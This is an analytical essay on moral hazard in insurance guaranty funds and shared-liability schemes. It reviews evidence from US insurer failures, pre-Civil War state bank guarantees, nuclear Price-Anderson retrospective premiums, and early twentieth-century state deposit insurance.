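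This makes it more likely that some of the growth was reckless, since stricter supervision should matter less for insurers that were merely unlucky. States might also hire more examiners because their insurers are risky, which would hide part of the benefit of supervision. But the budget and staff figures come only from 1990, while the failures span nine years. Because every state had a fund, the evidence supports the view that supervision restrained weak insurers, but it doesn't show whether those insurers were exploiting their customers' guarantees or their customers' inattention.

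Market conditions offer another explanation. Bohn and Hall (1998) report that some observers blamed the failures of the mid-1980s on price cuts by liability insurers earlier in the decade, and that others had noticed claims becoming larger and less predictable. GAO reviewed the period before Bohn and Hall's sample and found that failures broadly followed the industry's profit cycle. It identified no characteristics or trends common to the insurers liquidated from 1977 to 1986, which makes it harder to argue that insurers covered by guaranty funds consistently grow rapidly before they fail.

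A sample of failures also leaves out the companies a fund may have saved. When a sound insurer has an unlucky year, customers without a guarantee may leave because they expect it to fail, and their leaving may cause it to fail. A fund can prevent this by giving customers a reason to stay. Scharfstein therefore proposed starting with all distressed insurers and measuring how many took excessive risks, how many recovered without doing so, and whether the limits on guaranty payments made a difference.

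### Why failures cost so much

Bohn and Hall first suspected moral hazard because failed insurers cost so much. In their 1998 study they estimated the final cost of 87 liquidations that began between 1986 and 1991. On average, guaranty funds lost about $1.02 for every dollar of assets the insurer had reported in the year before it failed. Brian Hall updated the estimate to about $1.20, which is why their 1999 paper gives a range of 100–120%. The equivalent loss for banks and savings and loans in the 1980s was about 30 cents.

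The average is a poor guide to the cost of a typical failure. Costs were 213% of assets in the smallest size quartile, where insurers had average assets of $2.9 million, and ranged from 56% to 77% in the other three. A few small insurers ruined by natural disasters were especially expensive, because a storm can produce claims many times larger than such a company's assets.

Grace and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a larger sample. They studied 247 insurers that failed from 1986 to 1999, of which 186 drew on guaranty funds. Those 186 cost the funds an average of $1.09 per dollar of earlier assets, but the median was 54 cents. Including the 61 insurers that cost the funds nothing would lower the average to about 82 cents. Failed insurers still look more expensive than failed banks, but by less than the usual comparison implies.

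The cost can exceed 100% of an insurer's assets because an insurer can owe more than it owns. Bohn and Hall argue that most of the gap came from claims that insurers had underestimated. Between the second year before failure and the last, average assets fell by 1.3%, while reported liabilities rose by 14.5% and the cost of claims incurred during the year rose by 26%. Administration explained only a small part of the gap, making up about 16% of yearly costs at eight state funds with shared management.

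Insurers could have underestimated claims because of deliberate gambling, poor judgment or bad luck. If gambling through rapid growth was the main reason, insurers that grew fast should have cost much more to resolve. They did cost more in Bohn and Hall's regressions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Grace and colleagues found that failures cost more when the insurer had little capital or did more of its business in lines that guaranty funds cover generously, such as workers' compensation and personal insurance. Customers in those lines have less reason to monitor the insurer, as the moral hazard argument predicts. But fuller cover also raises the fund's bill even if insurers behave no differently. The study found no significant effect from long delays in paying claims, although Bohn and Hall had found higher costs in lines where such delays are common.

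Supervision also seems to affect cost. Insurers that operated in only one state were more expensive to resolve, even after controlling for size. Grace and colleagues suggest that a regulator may be slow to act against a local company, whereas when an insurer operates in several states, regulators in the other states press the home regulator to act. A larger regulatory budget, however, had no detectable effect on cost.

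Part of the loss arises after the failure. Hall estimates that liquidators hand over 37 or 33 cents per dollar of an insurer's earlier assets, depending on the version of the paper. Bohn and Hall took the 37-cent figure from a 1996 Harvard discussion paper. *Regulatory Free Cash Flow and the High Cost of Insurance Company Failures* (Hall 1998), a later version, gives 33 cents. The *Journal of Risk and Insurance* published the paper in 2000.

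Neither figure is the share of a claim that customers receive, because the fund makes up the shortfall on covered claims up to its limit. Hall concludes that recoveries were low both because the assets were worth much less than the accounts stated, which suggests poor supervision before the failure, and because liquidators, who pay their own expenses first, were reluctant to pass on the money. The cost of a failure therefore depends on the conduct of regulators and liquidators as well as the insurer's, so it is a poor measure of moral hazard on its own.

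### Newer evidence on weakened insurers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying insurers weakened by an outside event. *Capital Constraints and Risk Shifting* (Drexler and King, 2021) did this with hurricanes and other disasters, using data on about 900 US property and casualty insurers from 2004 to 2018. Because an insurer does not cause a hurricane, its behaviour afterwards is more likely to be a response to lost capital than the reason for the loss.

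Mutual insurers reacted by moving money from high-grade bonds into junk bonds, shares and alternative investments such as hedge funds and private equity. Stock insurers, which could raise new capital from investors, made no significant change. After three years, stock insurers had restored about 40% of the capital they had lost, compared with about 20% for mutuals, which cannot issue shares.

Lee and colleagues found that stock insurers, not mutuals, took more investment risk, but they examined what happened when a guarantee was introduced. Drexler and King examined what happened when insurers' capital fell under an existing guarantee. The mutuals in their study also held more capital on average and fewer junk bonds, so an insurer can be more cautious in ordinary times and still take more risk after a loss.

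The weakened mutuals bought more reinsurance, increasing it by twice as much as stock insurers did, so they were not simply gambling with guaranteed claims. Drexler and King explain that if a second disaster ruined a mutual, its policyholders would suffer twice, as owners and as claimants. Reinsurance protects them from that. Investment losses would fall largely on the mutual's other creditors, whom the law pays only after policyholders. By this explanation, the mutuals were shifting risk to creditors whom no guaranty fund protects, so limited liability and a shortage of capital could explain their behaviour without the fund.

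Investment risk is an incomplete measure because insurers can increase one kind of risk while reducing another, as these insurers did. Their overall capital ratios, which account for several kinds of risk, nevertheless fell by about twice as much as those of stock insurers after a loss of the same size.

Evidence on life insurers is mixed. In the 1980s, some sold pension plans guaranteed investment contracts, which promise a fixed return, and backed them with shares and junk bonds. Wells, Epermanis and colleagues found that managers of stock insurers, which shareholders own, were more likely to do this than managers of mutuals, which policyholders own. Yet Mutual Benefit, one of the prominent failures that the Cato Institute examined, was a mutual with a conservative reputation. Drexler and King also cite Divya Kirti's work on the financial crisis, which found that the life insurers with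 the largest losses reduced their risk-taking the most. A distressed insurer may try to protect what remains of its business instead of taking more risk.

None of these comparisons isolates the guarantee's effect, because they compare owners or losses rather than insurers with more and less protection. Florida's recent insurer failures don't isolate it either. The state had a guaranty fund long before United Property & Casualty collapsed in 2023, so the collapse doesn't show how the insurer would have behaved without one.

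Differences in coverage could provide a better test. If the guarantee drives risky growth, distressed insurers should grow faster where the fund covers nearly every customer in full than where it would leave large claims partly unpaid. Life insurance funds typically cover individual annuities up to $250,000, according to the Chicago Fed. A customer whose annuity pays $400 a month and has a present value of $400,000 would receive only $250 a month from the fund, and so has more reason to worry than someone whose annuity falls below the limit. For property insurance, Bohn and Hall proposed using the differences between states' limits, although they thought the variation was small.

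## Whether firms that share the bill restrain one another

A guaranty fund gives customers less reason to monitor their insurer, but it gives other insurers more reason to do so, because they pay if that insurer fails. Economists call this peer monitoring, and it is the main counter-argument to the moral hazard case. Competitors may also be better at monitoring than customers, since an insurer that keeps losing business to a rival's cheap policies can often tell whether the rival is efficient or is underestimating its claims.

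For peer monitoring to work, several conditions must hold:

1. Each firm's share of the cost, after any recoupment, is large enough to justify the trouble of watching.
2. Firms can see the risks their rivals are taking.
3. They have some power over a reckless rival, either directly or through a regulator who acts on their complaints.
4. They are few enough, or well enough organized, that each does not leave the work to the others.

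US guaranty funds give each insurer only a small stake in preventing another's failure. In the earlier example, an insurer with 5% of a state's market owes $10 million when a failure leaves a shortfall of $200 million. If spending $50,000 to investigate the weak company and press the regulator to act cut the chance of failure by one percentage point, the insurer would save $100,000 on average, more than it spent. But if a tax credit later returns the assessment and the insurer loses only $1.3 million in interest, the average saving falls to $13,000. No insurer of that size would then investigate alone, although all the insurers together would save $260,000. They would need a common inspector and a way to make everyone pay for it.

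### Life insurers in states with and without tax credits

Many states, but not all, give life insurers a tax credit for their assessments. In *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem*, Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan (1996) used this difference to test whether insurers take less risk when the industry bears the cost. The article appeared in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance* in 1997.

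They found that life insurers had lower overall stock market risk in states where taxpayers did not pay. These insurers held more risky assets, but they also held more capital, and the combination can make an insurer safer. For example, two insurers might each have assets of 100, one with capital of 5 and 10 invested in shares, the other with capital of 12 and 20 in shares. If share prices fall by 40%, the first loses 4 and has capital of 1 left, while the second loses 8 and has 4 left. A study of investments alone, such as Lee and colleagues', would wrongly rank the second insurer as riskier.

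The result supports peer monitoring. An insurer's own risk does not affect its bill, so a tax credit should make little direct difference to how much risk it takes. Pressure from other insurers, probably through regulators, would explain the pattern. A simpler explanation is that insurers that cannot recover their assessments may hold extra capital so that they can afford them. States that refuse a tax credit may also have stricter regulators or different kinds of insurers. Most large life insurers sell in many states, so a failure would cost competitors both in states that allow the credit and in states that refuse it.

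Brewer and colleagues also found that larger insurers and those with more franchise value took less risk, as the theory predicts. Risk fell as managers and directors owned more of the company, up to about 25% of the shares, and rose beyond that. For property insurers, by contrast, Downs and Sommer found more support for the risk-subsidy hypothesis than for the monitoring hypothesis.

### State bank guarantees before the Civil War

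Early American banks provide a better test, because some of them had direct power over one another. Before 1860, banks' own notes made up nearly half of the money they supplied, and people who held a failed bank's notes could lose their money. In 1829 New York became the first state to guarantee bank debts. The plan's author, Joshua Forman, took the idea from Canton, where merchants chartered to trade with foreigners were liable for one another's debts, according to the federal deposit insurer (FDIC 2024). Five other states followed New York between 1831 and 1858.

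New York, Vermont and Michigan relied on an insurance fund. New York's banks paid in 0.5% of their capital each year, up to a total of 3%. State commissioners examined the banks, but they could not stop a reckless one unless it was insolvent or had broken the law, and even then they had to ask a court.

Indiana's member banks guaranteed all of one another's debts and had no common fund. The law called them branches of the State Bank of Indiana, but each was an independent bank with its own shareholders and profits. The "State Bank" was a supervisory board made up of one director from each branch and several members appointed by the legislature. It examined every branch twice a year, received monthly reports, and could limit dividends and lending. Golembe and Warburton (1958) note in *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States* that the law required the board to suspend a branch whose mismanagement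 endangered the others. The branch had no right of appeal. Ohio and Iowa adopted similar boards and mutual guarantees, but added a fund to reimburse the banks that paid.

| State | Main guarantee | Could supervisors close a solvent bank that had broken no law? | Failures among members | What insured creditors received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Fund | No | 11 in the three years to 1842, and a few later | Valid claims paid, some after years |
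| Vermont | Fund | No | 2 | One bank's creditors paid after 12 years; less than half of claims paid at the other |
| Michigan | Fund | No | All but one closed within three years | Nothing from the fund |
| Indiana | Mutual | Yes | None | No losses |
| Ohio | Mutual, with fund | Yes | 4 | Paid in full |
| Iowa | Mutual, with fund | Yes | None | No losses |

New York's fund ran out of money in 1841, when four banks failed with claims of over $1.7 million and the fund had $572,000. The state had to sell nearly $1 million of bonds to pay creditors, and did not finish paying them until 1847. Noteholders who could not wait often sold their notes at a discount of 30% to 50%, according to Clement's history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

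Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, argues that these schemes controlled moral hazard to the extent that members had both a reason and the power to restrain one another. Calomiris (1989) had reached a related conclusion in *Deposit insurance*, arguing that the successful state schemes covered nearly all banks but were small enough for members to monitor one another closely.

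Vermont's experience suggests that a small membership is not enough. Its fund never had more than 16 banks, but they had little power over one another. Frequent inspection was not enough in New York either, where commissioners visited each bank three times a year until 1843.

### How much each bank had to lose

Mutual liability did not always prevent failures. Weber found that banks in the guarantee schemes generally failed about as often as uninsured chartered banks, or somewhat more often. Indiana was the striking exception. Ohio's member banks had powers similar to those of Indiana's, but four of them failed, one in 1852 after embezzlement and three in 1854 because their assets had lost value.

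Weber attributes the difference to how much each branch stood to lose. If an average branch failed in Indiana, each of the others would have had to pay about 20% of its capital. In Ohio the figure was about 5%. Indiana had 13 branches and Ohio about 33, so 12 survivors would have shared the loss in Indiana and about 32 in Ohio. If all branches were the same size, that would account for a factor of about 2.7 in the fourfold gap. The remaining factor of 1.5 would come from Ohio's narrower guarantee, which covered notes but not deposits.

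A stake large enough to make banks watch one another also makes one failure more likely to bring down others. The table extends Weber's figures to several failures at once, assuming equal branches and no recovery from the failed banks' assets.

| Branches failing together | Share of each survivor's capital, Indiana | Share of each survivor's capital, Ohio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 44% | 10% |
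| 3 | 72% | 16% |
| 4 | 107% | 22% |

Four simultaneous failures would have ruined all of Indiana's banks, whereas Ohio's could have survived them. Indiana's system was good at preventing isolated failures but vulnerable if many branches made the same mistake.

Members who fear a ruinous bill may also prefer to rescue a weak bank. In 1855 the president of Ohio's board argued for lending to branches short of cash, because the failure of one would probably have brought down several others. Golembe and Warburton count six distressed banks in Ohio, one in Indiana and one in Iowa that the schemes kept going, directly or through a successor. Indiana's record of no failures therefore includes at least one bailout. If owners expect a rescue, mutual liability can weaken the discipline it is meant to create, unless the board also replaces the managers or makes the owners pay.

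The Suffolk Bank of Boston shows how monitoring can work when a firm cannot leave it to others. From 1825 to 1858, it redeemed the notes of other New England banks, lent to those that ran short, and alone bore the loss if one failed. In the 1850s, members owed it about $1 million on average, roughly equal to its capital. Its president warned banks by letter about risky lending, and it could demand coin for a bank's notes. In four New England states, 24 of the 354 banks in the system failed (6.8%), compared with 47 of 325 banks in four nearby states (14.5%). The two regions differed in other ways, so the Suffolk Bank may explain only part of the gap.

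### Doubts about the Indiana story

Six states are a small sample, and they differed in more than their guarantees. Michigan started its fund just before the panic of 1837 and a long depression, while Ohio started after the recovery and Iowa after the panic of 1857. Timing therefore explains some of the contrast between funds and mutual guarantees, but it does not explain Indiana's success, since its scheme was only three years old in 1837. Golembe and Warburton could find no explanation except the quality of Indiana's supervision.

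Another possible explanation is franchise value. Indiana's branches were the state's only banks until the early 1850s, so their owners had profits to protect even without pressure from other branches. Hartley, an economist at Mount Holyoke College, also disputes the claim that cross-guarantees succeeded in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa.

The most detailed challenge comes from Goodspeed (2017), *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability*, which covers 972 banks in counties along state borders, where laws differed but economic conditions were similar. Banks in places with a mutual guarantee of all debts were 7.9 percentage points less likely to fail in the panic of 1837. Over the whole period, however, each additional year of such a guarantee was associated with a 1.2-point increase in the probability of failure. Where the guarantee covered only notes, each additional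 year was associated with a 2.2-point increase in that probability during the panic of 1857. Goodspeed's explanation is that perverse incentives take time to affect how banks behave.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the other records. Only Indiana had a mutual guarantee of all debts, and none of its guaranteed banks failed. None of Ohio's guaranteed banks failed in 1857. The conflict probably comes from how Goodspeed defines failure and mutual guarantees. Goodspeed counts a bank as failed if it was lending at one date and not at the next, which would include banks that closed or reorganized when their charters ended. Goodspeed also appears to classify banks by whether their state had a mutual guarantee, which would include banks outside the scheme. This matters a great deal in Indiana, where Golembe and Warburton found that 69 of the 70 banks that got into difficulty were outside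 the scheme. The border study therefore weakens the general case for bank guarantees more than the case for Indiana's board.

Goodspeed did find a consistent benefit from double liability, under which a failed bank's shareholders could lose their investment and up to the same amount again. Each additional year of double liability was associated with a probability of failure 1 percentage point lower in the panic of 1857. Double liability makes shareholders bear more of their bank's losses, so it does not depend on other banks noticing the risk.

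### Mutual schemes that failed

More than a century later, Ohio had another guarantee scheme that its members owned and controlled, the Ohio Deposit Guarantee Fund, which insured savings and loan associations. In March 1985 one member, Home State Savings Bank of Cincinnati, collapsed with losses larger than the fund could cover. Depositors then rushed to withdraw money from other members, and the governor temporarily closed about 70 of them.

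The Heritage Foundation's *The Ohio Banking Crisis* reports that the fund apparently had very little control over what its members did. It attributes this to the members' ownership of the fund, arguing that institutions are unlikely to object seriously to one another's practices and that an independent insurer with its own profits at stake would have watched them more closely. This is the opposite of the peer monitoring argument, that members will be strict with one another because they share the losses.

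Indiana's banks also controlled their own supervisor, so member control cannot be the whole problem. Indiana's system differed in that its board could close a mismanaged bank and each branch was liable for all the others' debts. Heritage also thought that recruiting members from other states would have spread the risk and might have prevented the wider run. That may be right, but members of a larger, more scattered group would have found it harder to watch one another.

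New York's self-insured workers' compensation groups failed even though each member was liable for the whole group's debts. Small employers in the same line of business had formed these groups to cover their workers' injury claims without buying ordinary insurance. In the late 2000s, a series of groups turned out to have collected far too little to pay their claims, and the state's Workers' Compensation Board billed current and former members for the deficits.

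These employers left the group's affairs to outside administrators, even though in principle they had more reason to monitor one another than any insurer in a guaranty fund. A small builder could not easily judge whether the group had reserved enough for injuries at hundreds of other firms, and low contributions seemed like a good deal until the claims came due. Members will not monitor one another under joint liability if they do not understand the risk or do not realize how much they could owe.

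### Shared liability for nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the best-known modern industry in which firms share liability for one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry can owe the public after an accident at a commercial reactor. Payment comes in two layers. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a Congressional Research Service report (2025) list the current amounts.

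The owner must first buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all large reactors in the country split the rest equally per reactor, up to about $158 million for each one. This payment is called a retrospective premium. With 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. The NRC puts the whole pool at more than $16 billion, probably because it includes a surcharge of up to 5% that the Act allows on top of the premium. Operators pay in annual instalments, and the cap rises with inflation every five years, according to the American Nuclear Society.

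Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of damage. Private insurance pays $500 million, and the remaining $2.5 billion comes to about $26 million per reactor. A company that owns ten reactors elsewhere owes $263 million for an accident it had nothing to do with. The charge for the reactor where the accident happened is the same $26 million. The premium therefore reflects risk no better than a guaranty fund assessment does, and any extra restraint must come from other operators.

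Reactor operators have a larger potential stake than most insurers, and they are few in number and know one another's technology. But their expected cost is much smaller than the potential bill because an accident is unlikely. If the chance of an accident that triggered the full premium were 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected cost would be about $16,000 per reactor per year, which is less than the cost of employing one engineer. Operators who worry about a very large bill may care more than this average suggests, but shared liability by itself is unlikely to justify an expensive inspection system.

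### What gives the industry's inspectors their force

US nuclear operators nevertheless have such a system. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant, grade its performance and report to its executives. INPO lets operators see one another's risks and gives them a common inspector, though it cannot close a plant.

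The timing suggests that shared liability was not the main reason for creating INPO. Congress had introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, capped at $5 million per reactor, and operators did not set up an inspection body in response. The private insurance layer covered the claims from Three Mile Island, so other operators paid nothing towards them, and no later accident has led to a retrospective premium. Congress raised the cap to $63 million in 1988, nine years after INPO was founded.

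Three Mile Island threatened the industry's permission to operate. A reactor of 1,000 megawatts that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year. If regulators closed it for a year because of an accident elsewhere, the lost revenue would be about twice today's maximum retrospective premium. An accident could lead to such a closure even if it harmed too few people to exhaust $500 million of insurance. Operators would therefore have had a strong reason to inspect one another even if each had been liable only for its own accidents.

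*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an article mainly about AI developers, treats an industry's shared reputation as a collective action problem. Every firm benefits if the others are careful, but each would prefer to spend less on safety itself. Trout also says insurers can discipline the firms they cover by charging risky firms more, requiring safety practices or refusing cover. In the nuclear industry, this pressure comes from the private insurance layer. A reactor owner must have that cover to operate, so losing it could force the plant to close.

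The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that there are limits to what INPO can do alone. In the mid-1980s INPO repeatedly warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management there, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

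## Charging firms before a failure or after it

Sharing the cost of failures rarely makes firms police one another, so any discouragement of risk has to come mainly from what a fund charges. Debate about those charges usually centres on whether to collect them before or after a failure. Whether a charge rises with the payer's own risk is a separate choice, so there are four combinations:

| | Charge follows size | Charge follows risk |
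| --- | --- | --- |
| Collected before a failure | New York's property and casualty fund; US deposit insurance until 1993 | US deposit insurance since 1993; UK Pension Protection Fund |
| Collected after a failure | Most US guaranty funds; the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums | Italy's main bank deposit fund until the mid-2010s |

Under New York's *Property/casualty insurance security fund* law (New York State Senate, 2014), each insurer pays 0.5% of the premiums it writes in the state. The UK's Pension Protection Fund pays pensions when an employer fails and its pension scheme is short of money. *Financial Risks and the Pension Protection Fund* (Blake, Cotter and Dowd, 2006) reports that at least 80% of the fund's levy depends on risk, including how underfunded the scheme is, how it invests and the employer's credit rating. Italy's fund collected nothing until a bank failed, then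 adjusted each surviving bank's share using ratios from its accounts. European rules adopted in 2014 made advance funding compulsory.

Timing can also vary within a state. NCIGF lists advance funds for workers' compensation in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, although both states charge for other kinds of insurance only after a failure.

### What collecting early can achieve

With advance funding, a firm that fails has usually paid something towards the cost of its failure. An insurer with $100 million of premiums a year would pay New York's fund $5 million over ten years. If it then failed and left a shortfall of $50 million, its payments would have covered a tenth of that. But a cautious insurer of the same size would have paid just as much.

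The failed firm may never have contributed, because many funds stop collecting once they reach a target. New York's fund stops collecting at $150 million and resumes when payouts take it below that level. Insurers that began contributing in 1970 stopped in 1973 and did not have to resume until 1988, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Alliance of American Insurers v. Chu* (1991). A company that entered the state in 1974 and failed in 1987 would have paid nothing.

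Basing a post-event charge on risk does not solve the problem either. In the earlier example, an insurer's owners gain 10 on average from a gamble that succeeds half the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another insurer fails, and that the fund then charges gamblers more. The owners pay only if the other insurer fails and their own gamble succeeds, which has a 5% chance if the two events are unrelated. Even if the fund took all 40 that the owners would then have, the charge would cost them only 2 on average, less than the 10 they gain by gambling.

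A charge of 15 collected before the outcome is known would stop the same gamble. Collecting early can therefore deter risk-taking, but only if the charge also depends on risk.

### How sound insurers respond to a rival's failure

Post-event charges can also change what healthy firms do. Abramson and colleagues studied 48 failures of home insurers between 2000 and 2016 to see whether solvent insurers withdrew from states where they expected to share the cost.

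An insurer might sell in Florida, Georgia and Ohio, while a rival sells only in Florida and Georgia. If the rival gets into trouble, the insurer can expect assessments in Florida and Georgia but not in Ohio. The study compares how the insurer's sales change in Florida and Georgia after the rival gets into trouble with how they change in Ohio. A problem that affects the whole insurer, such as a loss of capital, should reduce its sales in all three states, so it does not distort the comparison.

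Between the rival's first signs of distress and its liquidation, solvent insurers' annual premiums in the exposed states were about 6.5% lower than expected from the comparison, and after liquidation they were about 10.5% lower. The insurers were also 0.8 percentage points more likely to have left an exposed state altogether in the first period, and 1.3 points more likely in the second.

Abramson and colleagues suggest three reasons an insurer might cut its sales. A smaller market share reduces its assessment. Collecting less in premiums lowers the yearly cap on what it pays, which delays payment. And an insurer that must help pay a failed rival's claims becomes more exposed to the places where the rival did business, so it may sell less there to spread its risk.

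The first motive is plausible but not obviously strong. In the earlier example, an insurer with $200 million of premiums and 5% of the market owes $10 million. If it gives up a tenth of its premiums before the fund sets the bill, and competitors take those customers, its share falls to 4.5% and it saves $1 million. But if it normally earns 5 cents per dollar of premiums, it loses $1 million of profit a year. It breaks even if it returns to its former size after one year and loses money if it takes longer.

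Delaying payment is worth far less. If annual payments were capped at 2% of premiums, the smaller company would pay $3.6 million instead of $4 million in each of the first two years and make up the difference in the third. At 5% interest, the delay would save it about $60,000.

This makes the larger fall after liquidation hard to explain. Abramson and colleagues attribute it mainly to delay, because they assume an insurer can no longer change its total bill by then. But if most states base assessments on the previous year's premiums, as NCIGF reports, an insurer that shrank after the liquidation would still reduce its later assessments. That would be a better reason to withdraw, although a fall of 10% still looks large for a small and often recoverable charge.

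The study tested the third motive using the case of Sunshine State Insurance, a Florida company that failed in 2014 after an accounting error had overstated its capital. An insurer's assessment depends on its total premiums in the state, so a wish to reduce or delay the assessment cannot explain why the insurer cancels more policies in one county than in another. Other insurers canceled more in counties where Sunshine had a larger market share. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a cancellation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, about 3% of the average rate. The effect is small, and it could also arise if fragile companies cluster in counties that their competitors already want to leave.

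### Whether disasters or customers explain the withdrawal

A hurricane can ruin one insurer and persuade the others that the state is riskier than they thought. Customers may also lose trust in insurance after a failure and buy less of it. In either case, sales would fall even without a guaranty fund. The study tested these explanations by dividing the sample in several ways:

| Sample | Change in premiums, distress to liquidation | Change after liquidation |
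| --- | --- | --- |
| All states | −6.5% | −10.5% |
| All states except New York | −9.6% | −15.3% |
| Failures caused by disasters | −12.1% | −18.7% |
| Failures with other causes | −7.9% | −13.0% |
| Failures caused by disasters, in states the disaster missed | −8.5% | −10.7% |
| States with a tax credit for assessments | −6.2% | −5.8% |
| States without a tax credit | −16.9% | −32.6% |
| New York | −0.4% (not significant) | −0.5% (not significant) |

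The figures are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when small. The largest corresponds to a fall of about 28%. The second row is the right benchmark for the splits by cause and by tax credit, because each pair has the same number of observations as the sample without New York.

Sixteen of the 48 failures had causes such as bad management or accounting errors, and sound insurers withdrew after those too. When a disaster did cause the failure, they also withdrew from states it had missed. If a Florida hurricane bankrupts a company that also sells in Wisconsin, other insurers in Wisconsin face assessments although they have learned nothing new about local storms. These withdrawals are good evidence that insurers were not reacting only to a changed view of disaster risk. The evidence from states the disaster missed would be less convincing for two states on the same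 coast, where a storm in one may well change insurers' view of the other.

The tax credit helps separate insurers' decisions from customers' decisions, because it matters to insurers, while homeowners have no reason to care about it. With a credit, the $10 million assessment in the example costs the firm only about $1.3 million, so cutting sales by a tenth saves about $130,000 instead of $1 million. In states without a credit, exits rose by 3.4 percentage points before liquidation and 5 points after it, but they hardly changed in states with one, as expected if insurers withdrew to reduce their assessments.

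But insurers in states without a credit do not necessarily bear the cost, because some of these states, including Florida, let them pass it on through a surcharge. Florida may strongly influence the result, since at least fifteen insurers failed there between 2009 and 2023. Its insurers also had other reasons to leave. Comparing states that allow a surcharge with states where insurers must recover the cost through ordinary prices would be a better test.

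Abramson and colleagues also compared neighbouring ZIP codes on opposite sides of state borders from 2018 to 2022. While a local insurer was in distress, cancellations were 1.1 percentage points higher on the exposed side, against an average rate of 5.7%. The difference after liquidation was smaller and not statistically significant. Insurers decide which policies to cancel, so weaker demand is an unlikely cause. But the data do not identify the insurer, so some of the extra cancellations may have come from the distressed company as it tried to shrink.

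### How much New York can show

New York's result is the main evidence that advance funding prevents withdrawal. Its margin of error is about 3 to 4 percentage points, small enough to rule out falls as large as those elsewhere. But only three of the failures affected New York, so the estimate is less certain than that margin suggests. New York is also only one state, and the comparison cannot fully account for how its insurance market and regulator differ from those of other states.

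Abramson and colleagues treat contributions in New York as fixed in advance and unrelated to failures, but the statute only partly supports this. When payouts reduce the fund below $150 million, contributions resume for the kinds of insurance that produced the claims. A large failure can therefore lead to new charges in New York as well.

Unlike charges in other states, these stay at 0.5% of premiums, a quarter of the usual yearly cap, however large the shortfall. An insurer that cuts its premiums by $20 million saves only $100,000 a year in charges. The New York result may therefore be due as much to the low, predictable rate as to advance payment. If so, a post-event fund could reduce withdrawal by charging a small fixed rate for longer and borrowing to pay claims in the meantime.

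The study measures withdrawal by healthy insurers. It doesn't test whether weak insurers gambled more because a fund protected their customers, or whether New York's insurers took less risk than others. Withdrawal can still weaken a guarantee. If firms with a fifth of the market leave, those that remain must each pay a quarter more, and they may be the firms least able to afford it. *Is the U.S. Insurance Industry Resilient to Climate Change?* warns of long-term problems for private insurance markets when only some insurers pay for past losses.

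### Why funded bank guarantees can look worse

International evidence on banks seems to favour post-event funding. *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) examined 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. Explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where governments had deregulated interest rates and where institutions were weak. The harm tended to be greater if the scheme covered more deposits, held a standing fund, or was run by the government.

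The most direct explanation is that a fund makes the guarantee more believable. Depositors have less reason to worry about their own bank if the money is already there than if they have only a promise that other banks will pay later. The Chicago Fed describes a similar contrast in the United States, where life insurance customers cannot be sure when or how fully a post-event fund will pay, while bank depositors have little doubt about federal insurance. If credibility is the cause, an unfunded guarantee that everyone trusted would weaken discipline just as much.

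Alternatively, countries that build funds may differ from those that do not. They may have set up a scheme because their banks were already in trouble, which would make the scheme look more harmful than it was. Funds may also be more common where the government runs the scheme and covers most deposits. The finding is only about whether a fund existed, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the fund charged banks for their risk.

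Not all later studies find deposit insurance harmful. Chiaramonte, Girardone and colleagues cite research by Gropp and Vesala, which found that deposit insurance made European banks more stable in the 1990s. They also cite a study of listed banks in 96 countries, which found that banks were more stable where deposit insurance was more protective, especially during the financial crisis of 2007–08.

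### State bank funds before and after the crop boom

Eight US states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. Member banks paid a small yearly charge into a fund, based on their deposits and capital rather than on how risky their loans were. They could also face extra assessments in an emergency, up to a maximum, so the schemes charged banks both before and after failures.

*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) relies on the fact that banks with federal charters could not join the insurance schemes. It compares insured banks with uninsured banks in the same states and with both kinds of bank in neighbouring states. This avoids many of the problems of comparing countries, because the insured and uninsured banks shared a currency and a local economy.

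Insurance increased a bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25%, relative to what the comparison predicted. Insured banks also kept less protection against losses. Their cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets, and their capital by 2.6 points. Depositors put more money in uninsured banks that had more capital, made fewer loans and held less foreclosed property. These signs of safety influenced depositors much less when a bank was insured.

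Most of the change came in counties where crop prices soared during the First World War. Controlling for local crop values reduced the estimated effect on deposits to about a third of its size, and it was no longer statistically significant. The guarantee therefore seems to have mattered most where banks had an attractive gamble, in this case lending to farmers who were expanding while prices were high.

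Evidence from Nebraska and South Dakota helps to show that insurance itself attracted the deposits. Both states passed insurance laws in 1909, but these took effect only after further legislation, in 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. State banks gained little ground on federally chartered banks after the first laws, but much more once insurance was available. This weakens the argument that the same local conditions caused both the laws and the growth. It also suggests that depositors responded to a working guarantee, not just the promise of one. But all the schemes had funds, so the results cannot show how banks would have behaved under an equally trusted guarantee without a fund.

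A working paper by Aldunate used a similar method and found faster deposit growth but no increase in risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference from their own results to the paper's smaller sample, which covered only one year before and one year after each scheme began.

Crop prices collapsed after 1920. Every scheme suspended operations during the decade, and depositors lost money in all the states except Texas. The yearly charges had been too small to build an adequate reserve. The emergency assessments were capped, and they fell on banks that the price collapse had weakened.

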